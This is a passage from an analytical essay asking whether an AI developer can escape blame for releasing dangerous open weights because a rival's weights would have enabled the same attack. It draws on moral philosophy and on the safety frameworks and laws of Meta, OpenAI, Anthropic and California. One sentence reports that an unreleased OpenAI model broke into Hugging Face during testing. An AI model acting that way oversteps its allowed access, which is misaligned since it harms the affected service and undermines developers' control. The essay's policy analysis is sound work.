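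Greenblatt doubted that the ordinary economic benefits of open weights could justify this, but thought that their effect on the risk of AI systems taking control from humanity probably could. He put that risk at roughly 30 per cent, and expected AI to kill perhaps 20 per cent of people on average. Open weights let researchers outside the big companies retrain models and study how they work, and they make the public more aware of what AI can do.

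On those figures, the expected toll is about 1.6 billion deaths, so open weights would need to reduce it by only one part in 16,000 to offset a year of misuse. Because the required reduction is so small, the argument is hard to dismiss, but nobody can measure an effect of that size, which makes the argument hard to check. Greenblatt accepts that open weights could also increase the larger danger by helping outsiders build more capable AI.

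One critic replied that safety researchers had hardly used DeepSeek's largest open models and mostly worked with small ones, which become dangerous later than large ones. *Position* (2025), which argues that laboratories should have to publish small versions of their best models, gives this some support by counting more than 60 peer-reviewed safety studies that used models derived from Meta's Llama family. Greenblatt expected researchers to move to somewhat larger models, and noted that a medium-sized model can come close to the best available.

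Another problem for A is that Greenblatt compares having such open models with having none, but if B's weights are already out, researchers can study those. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) found that among research papers using a single model family, 22 per cent used Alibaba's Qwen and 0.7 per cent used OpenAI's gpt-oss. Many researchers evidently manage without an American alternative.

Greenblatt advised people worried about AI takeover not to campaign against releasing these models, but he did not recommend releasing them. He called it unilateral and aggressive for a company to do so unless an impartial body, such as a representative citizens' assembly, had made the decision. He also expected open weights to do more harm than good once models could speed up AI research substantially, perhaps by 50%. A developer that uses the argument in late 2026 therefore has to show that its model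 is still below that level.

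## When every developer can give the same excuse

Suppose A and B publish comparable models at the same time. A misuser draws on both, as in the both-used case, and kills 200 people in an attack. Each company can correctly point out that the other's weights would have been enough. If this excuses A, it also excuses B, and then neither company is responsible for the deaths, even though there would have been no attack if both had withheld their weights.

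Whoever misuses the weights is still to blame. But if only one company had published such weights, it could not have said that others would have made the harm possible anyway. It is hard to believe that a second company could free both of blame by doing the same dangerous thing.

### Blaming the set or the pair

The philosopher Derek Parfit discussed a case like that of the two shooters in 1984. He accepted that neither shooter harms the man, but argued that both act wrongly, because an act that harms nobody by itself can still be wrong if it belongs to a set of acts that together harm somebody. The man would have lived if neither had fired, so the two shots together harm him. The same reasoning applies to the two releases.

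The difficulty is deciding who belongs to the group. The attack would not have happened if A, B and a baker had all acted differently, but the baker has nothing to do with it. Parfit's answer was to take the smallest group who would have prevented the harm if they had all acted differently. That excludes the baker, but it also seems to exclude A and B, because the misuser could have prevented the attack alone. To include the developers, we have to assume that the misuser is determined to attack and ask which *developers* could have prevented it. This assumption is reasonable when judging release decisions, but it is an addition to Parfit's rule.

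The rule is also lenient towards followers. If A would have held back had B done so, B could have prevented the attack alone, so the smallest group contains only B. Parfit accepted a similar result in another example. X tricks a man into drinking a poison that will soon kill him painfully. Y then saves someone else's life in a way that kills the man instantly and painlessly. Parfit thought that only X harms the man, since Y would not have killed him if X had not poisoned him first. That seems right for Y, who was saving a life, but much too generous to a company that waits for a rival to publish so that it can use the excuse.

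Frank Jackson held that the morality of an action depends on the difference it makes. On his view, A's release and B's release may each be right, given what the other company was doing, but the pair still does wrong by making both releases. Similarly, if everybody on a motorway is driving at 90 miles an hour, a driver who slows to 60 alone may cause a crash, so each driver is right to keep up even though what they are all doing together is wrong.

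The objection is that nobody can act on this verdict. A and B have no joint board that could have decided differently, and the victims' families can't get an apology from the two companies as a pair. If neither company has to answer for what the pair did, blaming the pair doesn't help the families. Jackson's view is more useful to a government, because it shows why a speed limit can be justified even when no single driver ought to slow down.

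### When nobody is responsible

Braham and van Hees, in *Voids or Fragmentation*, call an outcome a responsibility void if it results from what several people did but none of them is responsible for it. On their account, people are responsible for an outcome if they acted autonomously, contributed to it causally (by the NESS test) and had a reasonable opportunity to avoid contributing. People can meet the last condition even if they could not have avoided the outcome itself.

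*An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility* (Braham and van Hees 2009) illustrates this with two snipers. Both shoot the victim, and the second would have fired whatever the first did. The first sniper could not have saved the victim, but he is responsible for the death because he could have avoided being a cause of it. By this reasoning, there is no responsibility void in the both-used case, because each developer could have kept its weights private.

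The same paper applies the account to herders who share a pasture. Each does best by grazing as many animals as possible, whatever the others do, and together they ruin the land. Every herder who contributed is responsible if some reasonable restriction would have kept them from being a cause. A herder doesn't have to keep every animal at home if their family would starve as a result. Similarly, A may not have to risk bankruptcy, but it could perhaps publish a smaller model or wait a few months.

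A void can also seem to arise inside a single company. The philosopher Philip Pettit imagined three workers deciding whether to give up some pay for a safety device. They vote by majority on whether the danger is serious, whether the device works and whether they can afford the loss. Each worker answers no to a different question, so all three oppose the pay cut. But every question gets two yes votes, and the cut goes through. A's directors could approve a release in the same way, even though each opposes it for a different reason. Braham and van Hees reply that there is a void only if it would have been unreasonable for a member to vote against their own opinion on one question to stop the result.

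They do accept that some voids are real. In one example, two friends agree to meet but forget to say whether at Grand Central Station or Café Central. They guess differently and miss each other, and neither had a better way of choosing. Two developers could similarly fail to coordinate if each wanted to follow a common release standard but they picked incompatible ones. However, companies can talk to each other, so they can rarely claim they had no better way of choosing.

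Braham and van Hees prove that, for a large class of decision procedures, there are only two ways to rule out every void. One is to give somebody the power to force any outcome, as a licensing authority with the final say over every release would have. The other is to let different people be responsible for different features of the outcome. For example, both developers might be responsible for the attack, but only A for the fact that the misuser could carry it out on a cheap computer. Both ways have drawbacks, but those of the second seem minor.

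The more serious weakness is that Braham and van Hees deliberately leave open what counts as "reasonable". A will say that withholding its model would have been unreasonable, because it would have deprived honest users without saving anybody. B will say the same, and anyone who accepts both arguments excuses both developers again.

### Two buttons

Sartorio has an example in which this excuse is much harder to accept. A leak at a chemical plant will cause an explosion unless two workers in different rooms press their buttons at the same moment. They have no time to contact each other, but both know what they are supposed to do. Each decides to keep reading a magazine, and the plant explodes. Neither could have prevented the explosion alone, because the other didn't press their button. Sartorio argues that both are still responsible, because the explosion happened as a result of both behaving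 badly, and neither worker's wrongdoing excuses the other's.

In a variation, a machine controls the other button, which gets stuck. Sartorio thinks the remaining worker is lucky. Like John, who didn't know about the sharks, this worker is responsible for not trying but not for the explosion.

In Sartorio's view, the failure to press *both* buttons caused the explosion. The worker's own failure didn't cause it, whether a person or a machine controlled the other button, so on this view what the worker's failure caused doesn't explain the difference between the two cases. When two people produce the joint failure by behaving badly, each is responsible for it, and therefore for the explosion that it caused.

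Two developers are in a similar position if preventing the attack required both to keep their weights private. Their joint failure to do so then caused the attack. Sartorio's reasoning seems to imply that A is responsible even in the not-used case, because the misuser would have used A's weights if B had held back. This is harsher than the NESS test, under which A caused nothing in that case.

Two differences favour A, though. A worker loses nothing by pressing a button, while holding back the weights may leave honest users worse off. Each worker also had to decide without knowing what the other would do. In the already-available case, A knows that B's weights are out for good, like a worker who can see on a screen that it is too late for the other button to be pressed. Sartorio says that a worker has no excuse merely because the other was determined not to press, but knowing that pressing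 can no longer help is different. The example therefore fits best when the companies decide at about the same time, or when B has not yet released.

On Sartorio's view, it also matters how B's weights became public. If a software fault had published them, the case would be like that of the stuck button, and A would not share responsibility for a joint failure. Sartorio notes that Parfit seems to have thought it could not matter morally whether the other contributor was a person or a natural mechanism. The victims of an attack might well agree with Parfit, since A gave the misuser the same help either way.

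In *Four Friendly Critics*, the legal philosopher Michael Moore (2012) reaches the opposite conclusion about the two workers. He holds that if either person's failure to act would have been enough for the harm, neither is responsible for it. According to Mumford and Anjum's *With Great Power Comes Great Responsibility*, Moore bases responsibility for omissions on the ability to prevent the harm. Neither worker had that ability. Moore's reply to Sartorio consists largely of competing intuitions about similar cases, so readers who don't share his intuitions have little reason to adopt his view.

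Moore's view would help A less than it first appears. *Two Wrongs Do Not Make a Right* (Sartorio, 2012) explains that Moore treats acts and omissions differently. On his view, acts can be causes, so two people whose shots each suffice to kill can both be responsible, but omissions can't be causes. Publishing weights is an act even if A calls it a "failure to hold back", just as shooting a man is more than a failure to hold fire. Moore's view helps A more when critics complain about something A failed to do. If a safety scheme would have worked only with both companies in it and neither joined, Moore would excuse both for the resulting harm, while Sartorio would excuse neither.

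Sartorio has the stronger argument, at least when two companies decide at the same time. Moore can still blame each worker for not trying. But on his view nobody is responsible for the explosion itself, only because both workers neglected their jobs instead of just one.

### Whether blame shrinks as developers multiply

Now suppose that the misuser consulted ten comparable models from ten companies. It would be wrong to assign each company a tenth of the blame, because A could then reduce its own share by encouraging other companies to publish dangerous weights.

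The philosopher Alex Kaiserman calls this way of thinking the pie fallacy, because it treats responsibility as a fixed amount for people to divide. He argues that a person's responsibility for an outcome depends on the person, the outcome and the connection between them, not on how responsible anyone else is. If two assassins' bullets strike at the same moment and either alone would have killed the victim, each assassin is as responsible as if he had fired alone.

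Kaiserman does think an assassin is less responsible if the victim was so hardy that it took two bullets to kill him, because each shot was then only part of the cause of death. But this doesn't depend on the second assassin's guilt, since the first would also be less responsible if the second gun had fallen off a shelf and gone off by itself.

Chockler and Halpern's formula gives the reverse ranking. Each assassin's degree of responsibility is 1/2 if either bullet was enough and 1 if the killing required both. Kaiserman thinks they commit the pie fallacy. But his own ranking is awkward for A's critics. Suppose the attack needed A's model for planning and B's for correcting mistakes. A could then have prevented the attack on its own, yet on Kaiserman's view A is *less* responsible than if B's model had been enough. One can agree that blame is not a pie and still reject that ranking, for example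 by giving weight to what each company could have prevented.

The total blame may also be too small to match the harm. Da Silva (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps*, describes cases in which individuals are responsible but their combined responsibility seems insufficient, and mentions the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill as an example philosophers have used. An attack made possible by ten slightly careless releases might seem similar. If Kaiserman is right, the ten companies' shares of responsibility don't have to add up to a fixed total. The victims might still object if each company deserved only mild criticism for its part in a catastrophe.

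Compensation can be divided among companies because the victims' losses come to a certain sum. If ten companies owe it together, each may pay less than a single company would. A could therefore owe less without being any less to blame.

### A baseline that rises with every release

The excuse also becomes easier to use over time, because each release becomes part of the baseline for judging the marginal risk of the next. Suppose companies A and B take turns publishing model weights, and each has a rule that no release may raise the yearly risk of serious misuse by more than 10 per cent. If the risk starts at 100, A's first release can take it to 110, B's to 121 and A's next to about 133. After eight releases, the risk can more than double, to about 214, without either company breaking its rule.

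Tse and colleagues warn that small increases can add up in this way even when each release looks acceptable. In Parfit's harsher version of Glover's bandits, each of many torturers adds too little pain to notice. Gunnemyr counts each torturer's flip of a switch as one of the many causes of the pain, so on that account a company can't escape responsibility just by keeping its additions small.

When the companies take turns, their additions at least account for the whole increase. A's four releases add 54 points and B's add 60. But suppose that they publish equally dangerous models in the same week, eight times, and that each company treats the other's release as certain:

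| Round | Risk before | Risk after | Added by A, given B's release | Added by B, given A's release | Added by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 110 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 2 | 110 | 121 | 0 | 0 | 11 |
| 3 | 121 | 133.1 | 0 | 0 | 12.1 |
| 8 | 194.9 | 214.4 | 0 | 0 | 19.5 |
| All eight | 100 | 214.4 | 0 | 0 | 114.4 |

Together the two companies have more than doubled the risk, but each can now say truthfully that none of its releases made any difference, given what the other was publishing.

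One remedy is to compare every release with what was available on a fixed date, such as the start of the year. Used alone, this would be unfair to a company that publishes a harmless copy of what is already out. Comparing a release with what is currently available shows what it adds, but a fixed baseline is better for detecting drift across the industry. Tse and colleagues similarly recommend that developers periodically review whether cumulative trends in capability have shifted the appropriate threshold for release.

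Whether the risk grows over time also depends on what defenders do. If each release raises the risk by 10 per cent and defenders then cut it by 10 per cent, it falls slightly each time (1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99), from 100 to about 92 after eight releases. So a run of increasingly capable models doesn't prove that the danger is growing, but a developer that relies on better defences needs evidence that they offset the risk each release adds.

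### What A owes if holding back alone is futile

Even if A is right that holding back alone would have saved nobody, it could still have done something useful if it had a realistic chance of persuading B to hold back too. A worker at the chemical plant who had time to telephone the other room, but didn't, could hardly use the excuse that pressing one button was pointless. If joint restraint would have prevented the attack that killed 200 people, and there was even a one-in-ten chance that B would agree to it, asking B would have saved 20 lives on average.

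All the duties that follow assume that it would be better for both companies to withhold their models than for both to release them. If the good the models would do for honest users outweighs the harm misusers could do with them, the companies have no reason to withhold them, together or separately.

A's most direct option is a conditional commitment. The obvious promise is "we will hold back if B does", but if both companies make it, both can publish without breaking it, because neither has held back. It would be better for A to promise to keep its weights private until a stated date *unless* B publishes comparable ones first. If B promises the same, both start by holding back, and each can easily see whether the other has published. (Some safety policies use conditions the other way round, to let a developer relax its safeguards if a rival goes without them.)

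A sincere commitment also changes who is responsible if B publishes anyway. A would have held back if B had, so B could have prevented the attack by itself, and Parfit's smallest group contains only B. Unlike a company that waits for its rival to publish first, A has given B a reason to hold back.

The duty no longer applies to the current model if B has already released comparable weights, though A can still make an offer about the next one. The duty is weaker if there are so many capable developers that no realistic number of promises would be enough, or if waiting would deprive honest users of something they urgently need.

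A should also disclose what it knows. If its tests show that both models would help an attacker, B and the government may not know this, so A needs to tell them before it publishes, while they can still respond. Z.AI left some time for this with GLM-5.3 in August 2026. According to Tse and colleagues, it first let vetted security partners evaluate the model in controlled settings, then widened access, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. A need not publish test results if the details would guide attackers, but it could share them privately with a government institute.

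Competition law can forbid rivals to agree privately to withhold a product. That would be a good reason for A not to make such a deal with B, but A could still ask a regulator to set a common limit. A also does not have to keep asking B forever. One unanswered letter would not be enough, but if B has considered a serious offer and refused it, and nothing has changed since, A has done what it could.

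Finally, A should not lobby against a limit that would bind both companies. A says it would hold back if B had to, and such a limit would require B to hold back. A can reasonably oppose a badly designed rule, such as one that exempts B because B is based abroad or one that bans models too weak to be dangerous, but it should say which rule it would accept. A might reply that other companies would have defeated the limit without its help. This is the no-difference argument again, and A would need separate evidence for it, because lawmakers might have paid less attention to those companies if a leading developer had publicly supported the limit.

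## How safety rules treat rivals' releases

Some developers and governments have rules about when a model is too dangerous to release. Whoever writes such a rule has to decide whether B's weights count among the tools a misuser already has. If they do, A's model may seem to add almost nothing; otherwise, what matters is how much A's own model would help. The choice is much like the one between the but-for test and Gardner's view that an accomplice's help must contribute to the wrong but need not be necessary for it.

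### Meta's two tests

Meta has tried both approaches. In February 2025, Meta (2025) published a framework built around "threat scenarios", which are ways somebody might use a model to bring about a catastrophe. Meta would place each model at one of three levels:

- Critical: the model would "uniquely enable" somebody to carry out a threat scenario, and Meta cannot reduce the risk. Meta stops developing it.
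- High: the model gives "significant uplift" towards a scenario without enabling anybody to carry it out. Meta does not release it.
- Moderate: the model gives no significant uplift. Meta can release it.

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* replaced these rules in April 2026. The main test is now whether a model could "substantially contribute" to a threat scenario, which Meta defines as being "a material factor" in the outcome. A model that uniquely enables an outcome is "an essential controlling factor" in it.

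Suppose A's model would let a small group of moderately skilled people carry out an attack they currently can't. If nobody has published anything similar, the model uniquely enables the attack and contributes substantially to it. Now suppose B published comparable weights last month. The group no longer needs A's model, but it would help them as much as before if they used it.

| Test | B has published nothing | B's comparable weights are out |
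|---|---|---|
| "Uniquely enable" (2025, critical level) | A's model meets the test, so A must stop development unless it can reduce the risk | A's model no longer meets the test |
| "Substantially contribute" (2026, high level) | A's model meets the test, so A may deploy it only with proven safeguards | No change |

The 2025 rules were stricter than the top row suggests, because a model below the critical level could still reach the high one. Whether it did depended on what Meta compared it with. If the comparison includes B's weights, A's model gives no significant uplift either, and A can release it.

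Meta also made a mistake in its 2025 reasoning. It argued that if a model does not uniquely enable an essential step towards a catastrophe, nobody can use the model to cause that catastrophe, because the step is still a barrier. This is true if the model is too weak to overcome the barrier. It is false if the model can overcome the barrier and fails the uniqueness test only because B's model can too.

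Under the new wording, A could argue that a model is not a "material factor" if the attackers could easily have used another one. But Meta's definitions count against this reading because they contrast a material factor with an essential one, so a factor can presumably be material without being essential.

### How B's weights can still affect the result

Meta made another change that may matter more than the new test. Both versions of the framework cover only "net new" outcomes. In 2025 this meant outcomes that nobody could yet bring about with existing tools and resources. Once B's weights had made an attack feasible, it might no longer count as net new, and the framework would then not cover it. The 2026 version measures this against what people could do with existing tools "but without access to general-purpose AI", so B's release no longer excludes the attack. Meta made a similar change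 to its cyberattack scenarios, which used to compare the cost of an attack with black-market prices and now compare it with what would be feasible without frontier AI.

The 2025 framework also applied only to models that matched or exceeded the most advanced ones, so A's model could fall outside it just because rivals had moved ahead. The 2026 framework covers any model trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations, however far ahead rivals are. If Meta has found that a model could contribute substantially to a catastrophe, the 2026 framework also covers any model at least as advanced as that one.

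Meta's tests still take rivals' models into account. An uplift study measures a model's contribution by comparing people who attempt a task with the model to a control group who attempt it without. Meta defines the control group as people with access to existing resources, including "existing AI models". Suppose 10 per cent of people can do a dangerous task with textbooks and the internet, and 30 per cent can do it with either A's model or B's. A's model then gives an uplift of 20 percentage points if the control group has no AI, but none if the control group has B's model.

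A developer that relied only on this kind of study could conclude that its model contributes nothing to an attack, even though the model would make the attack three times as easy as it is without AI. It would be better to run both comparisons. The comparison without AI measures how much help A would be giving, which is what the "substantially contribute" test is about, and the comparison with B's model measures the marginal risk.

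Part of the definition of the critical level also still uses "uniquely enable". A model is now critical if developing it further could contribute substantially to a threat scenario, or if deploying it could uniquely enable one and Meta cannot reduce the risk. B's release might therefore move A's model from critical to high. That could relax some controls on development, but at either level Meta may deploy the model only after safeguards reduce the risk to moderate or lower.

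Meta called its new framework "more rigorous" in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026). It is more rigorous about rivals, but Meta also changed the instruction for the critical level from "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations", and for the high level from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". The difference is smaller than it sounds, because the 2025 rules also allowed Meta to release a model once it had reduced the risk to moderate.

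### Muse Spark, from closed to open

Meta soon had to apply the new rules. In April 2026, after years of publishing the weights of its Llama models, it launched Muse Spark, which VentureBeat described as proprietary. Meta judged in its *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* that the model probably reached the high level for chemical and biological risks before safeguards. Its tests could not rule out that the model would contribute materially to a threat scenario. Meta then trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, added systems to detect persistent misuse, and monitored users' behaviour over time. With these safeguards, it rated the remaining risk as moderate or lower.

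The report includes scores that Meta could have used to make A's argument. They come from tests of "bottlenecks", the difficult steps that tend to hold attackers back, and compare Muse Spark with three open models that Meta does not name:

| Bottleneck test | Muse Spark | Strongest open model | Other two open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical threats | 66.7 | 53.3 | 0 and 0 |
| Biological threats | 50.0 | 56.3 | 25 and 29 |
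| Operational execution | 92 | 92 | 62 and 33 |

Meta rated Muse Spark as high risk even though anybody could already download a model that did slightly better on biological threats and equally well on operational execution. The rating is what one would expect if Meta was asking whether its model would contribute to an attack, and it suggests that the new wording had some effect. The evidence is limited, because Muse Spark led on chemical threats, which might have justified the rating even under the old test.

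Meta may have had commercial reasons for keeping the weights private, but the system's refusals and Meta's monitoring also depended on keeping them private. Meta reported that its deployed system refused or safely answered 98 per cent of requests in one test of dangerous biology, but we can learn little from that figure about what a misuser could do with the weights. In its April framework, Meta says that for open releases it will assume attackers can retrain the model, and will train it in dangerous subjects itself to find out how capable it could become.

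In August, alongside Zuckerberg's essay, Meta promised to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 within a few weeks (Ars Technica, *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot*, 2026). Meta did not promise the same for every later version. When Muse Spark 1.3 came out on 2 September, Meta would not say whether it would publish the weights (Constantin, *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*, 2026). Muse Spark Open followed on 15 October.

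In its announcement, Meta defended that release on the grounds that the model had received the extra safety training and met the thresholds in Meta's own framework, now called the Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework. It did not point to rivals. This is a better kind of defence than A's, because it is about Meta's own model and outsiders can check it by downloading the weights.

Meta also couldn't easily have claimed that the release added nothing, because it advertised Muse Spark Open as the first model in its class to run on a desktop, using two Apple Mac Studio computers. If that is true, the release gave something new to people who can't rent or buy larger machines, and a few of them may misuse it.

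In April, Meta thought that Muse Spark without safeguards was probably high risk, but by October it had published a version whose safeguards users can try to remove. The announcement leaves the reason unclear. The open version may contain less information about dangerous biology, or its safety training may be unusually hard to undo. Meta may also have changed its thresholds, or started to count comparable open models as part of the existing risk. Only this last explanation would make B's weights part of Meta's defence.

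Meta's announcement describes the results as showing "strong safeguards across risk categories measured", but we can't tell from this which explanation is right. Meta put the detailed results in the model card and said a full evaluation report would follow. In its April framework, it had promised to update a model's safety report promptly if moving from closed deployment to open release materially changed the assessment. The results of hostile fine-tuning, and the baseline Meta compared them with, would be the most useful part of such a report for A's critics.

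### OpenAI's clause on less careful rivals

OpenAI has reserved the right to use something close to A's argument. In OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company said that it might adjust its safety requirements if another leading developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It set itself four conditions:

- It would first rigorously confirm that the risks had really changed.
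- It would publicly acknowledge that it was making an adjustment.
- It would assess that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It would keep its own safeguards at a more protective level.

These conditions exclude some of the weakest uses of the argument that others would have made the harm possible anyway. The rival must already have released its system, so OpenAI could not invoke the clause just because a rival would release one later. OpenAI would also have to explain itself publicly before anything went wrong, unlike a developer that first cites its rivals after an attack. The third condition is essentially that the change makes no difference, though the word "meaningfully" allows for a small difference.

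The clause also requires more candor than Meta's old test did. OpenAI's full 2025 framework measures how much more a model would help a novice create a biological weapon than would the tools available in 2021, when no comparable model existed. A rival's release therefore can't make OpenAI's own model count as less dangerous. If OpenAI changes its precautions in response to such a release, it has to say so.

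The main objection is that the least careful company could set the standard for everybody. Suppose we score safeguards from 0 to 10, and three companies with the same clause each score 8. A fourth company releases a dangerous model with safeguards that score 2. Each of the three could drop to 3 and still be more protective than the fourth. If each assumed the other two would do the same, each could also conclude that its own change hardly affected the total risk. The third condition prevents this only if a company considers what would happen if the others also used the clause.

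OpenAI could reply that strict safeguards do little good if they drive users to a rival that has none. This is plausible for closed services, where a slightly less restrictive model might keep many people from using a much worse one. The argument is less plausible for weights, because people who want to misuse B's weights can still get them whatever A publishes. The fourth condition is also hard to meet when users can remove the safeguards.

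It is unclear how long the clause will last. In August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). One of its unreleased models had broken into Hugging Face during testing, and another, Astra, seemed to be approaching the framework's critical level for cyberattacks. But OpenAI was still applying the framework on 1 September, when it confirmed that Astra had reached that level, and its *Path to Astra* links to the April 2025 version. So announcing the rewrite did not by itself remove the clause.

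Other companies' policies include similar reservations. In its Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024, Anthropic said it might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent protection. Like A, it reasoned that its own contribution to the risk would then be small. But it also promised to acknowledge the overall danger and to press the US government for regulation.

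Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 was vaguer. It said that the company's adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones, because society would be safe only if all the relevant developers did so. Both companies have since revised their policies. Google DeepMind's point also applies to the two workers at the chemical plant, but a worker who says "I may not press mine unless you press yours" makes the explosion more likely. A commitment to hold back until a stated date, like the one A could offer B, avoids this problem.

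### Laws that leave other models out

SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier AI, addresses the problem in its definition of catastrophic risk. The definition covers a foreseeable and material risk that a model will "materially contribute" to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than a billion dollars in damage, in a single incident. This is a test of contribution, like Meta's current one. The law makes an exception for information a model provides if that information is publicly available in much the same form from a source *other than* a foundation model (a large general-purpose AI model).

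Under this exception, A can point to a textbook but not to B's weights, even when both give the misuser the same help. The best reason for the difference is that B can point to A's weights in return. If each company could treat the other's model as part of the background, both could publish and neither would count as having created a catastrophic risk. A textbook that has been in libraries for decades doesn't raise this problem, because nobody wrote it expecting A's model to excuse it.

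The exception still leaves a gap. If users of B's model post its answers on a public website, the website is arguably a source other than a foundation model, and A could rely on it. The gap is probably narrow, because a few published answers are a poor substitute for a model that can respond to follow-up questions and correct a misuser's mistakes. A could not use them to dismiss everything its own model can do.

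European law exempts some open models from its transparency duties, but Constantin points out that the exemption doesn't cover frontier models. The developer of a model with "systemic risk" has further duties, whether or not the weights are open. According to Tse and colleagues, these include evaluating the model, testing it against hostile users, reporting serious incidents and maintaining cybersecurity. A company that modifies somebody else's model can also become responsible for it if the changes significantly affect the model's capabilities or risk. These duties apply even if B has published comparable weights.

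B's progress can still affect which models count as having systemic risk. The EU's AI Act defines the relevant capabilities as those that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, so a model could in principle lose that status as others improve. To guard against this, the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations qualifies. Meta's 2026 framework uses a fixed computing threshold for the same purpose, but sets it ten times as high.

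The EU's Code of Practice, which sets out how companies can comply with the Act, lets A do less testing of its own if it can show that its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. A must also know enough about the reference model and have no good reason to think that its risks are unacceptable. OpenAI's clause, by contrast, says that OpenAI may relax its precautions because a rival's model is dangerous. The Code's rule doesn't help A in the cases that matter most here, in which B's weights were good enough for a mass killing.

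### Precautions that depend on the closed frontier

The framework that Concordia AI and Z.AI published in late 2026 gives existing models a larger role. Tse and colleagues recommend intensive testing for open models that exceed the best closed ones. They recommend that open models at about the same level go through standardised evaluations and follow shared safety guidance, and that those far behind receive lighter checks.

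Here B's release affects how carefully A has to test its model. That is easier to defend than letting B's release decide whether A may publish, because a regulator or company has limited time for testing and should spend most of it on the models that might add the most danger. The problem is that the rule uses closed models as the yardstick. If a closed laboratory makes a large advance, A's model can move overnight from the intermediate level of testing to the lightest, even though misusers have nothing new to download.

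Their decision about release itself depends less on rivals. A developer should place a model in one of three zones:

- Green: the risk is broadly acceptable, even from copies with the safeguards removed. The developer can publish the weights.
- Yellow: the risk is tolerable only with further measures. The developer should release in stages or restrict who gets access.
- Red: the model has crossed a line that the framework treats as unacceptable. The developer should suspend the release.

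Tse and colleagues set the boundaries by weighing the danger from a release against society's ability to withstand it. They also argue that an open model should count as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a closed one, because an open model's developer can't restrict or monitor its users.

On this approach, B's release could count against A's release as easily as for it. If hospitals and security teams are already struggling with attacks that use B's weights, society can absorb less additional harm, and A should be more cautious. If B's release has instead led defenders to fix the weaknesses that both models could exploit, A's release may be safer than before. In either case, A would need evidence about the defences, beyond the fact that B's weights are available.

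Tse and colleagues give the example of GLM-5.3, and report that Z.AI staged its release because people could use the model for harm as well as good. This is partly Z.AI's account of its own conduct, since the company helped write the framework. But the example shows that a developer has more choices than publishing at once or never, which weakens A's claim that its only choices were to release or leave the field to B.

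A rival may publish while a developer is still working through these stages. The framework recommends new tests after a material change in the training, design, tools or release method of the developer's own model, but it does not list a rival's release as a reason to retest. If B published comparable weights halfway through A's staged release, A might reasonably conclude that waiting had become less useful, but it would still have to finish testing its own model.
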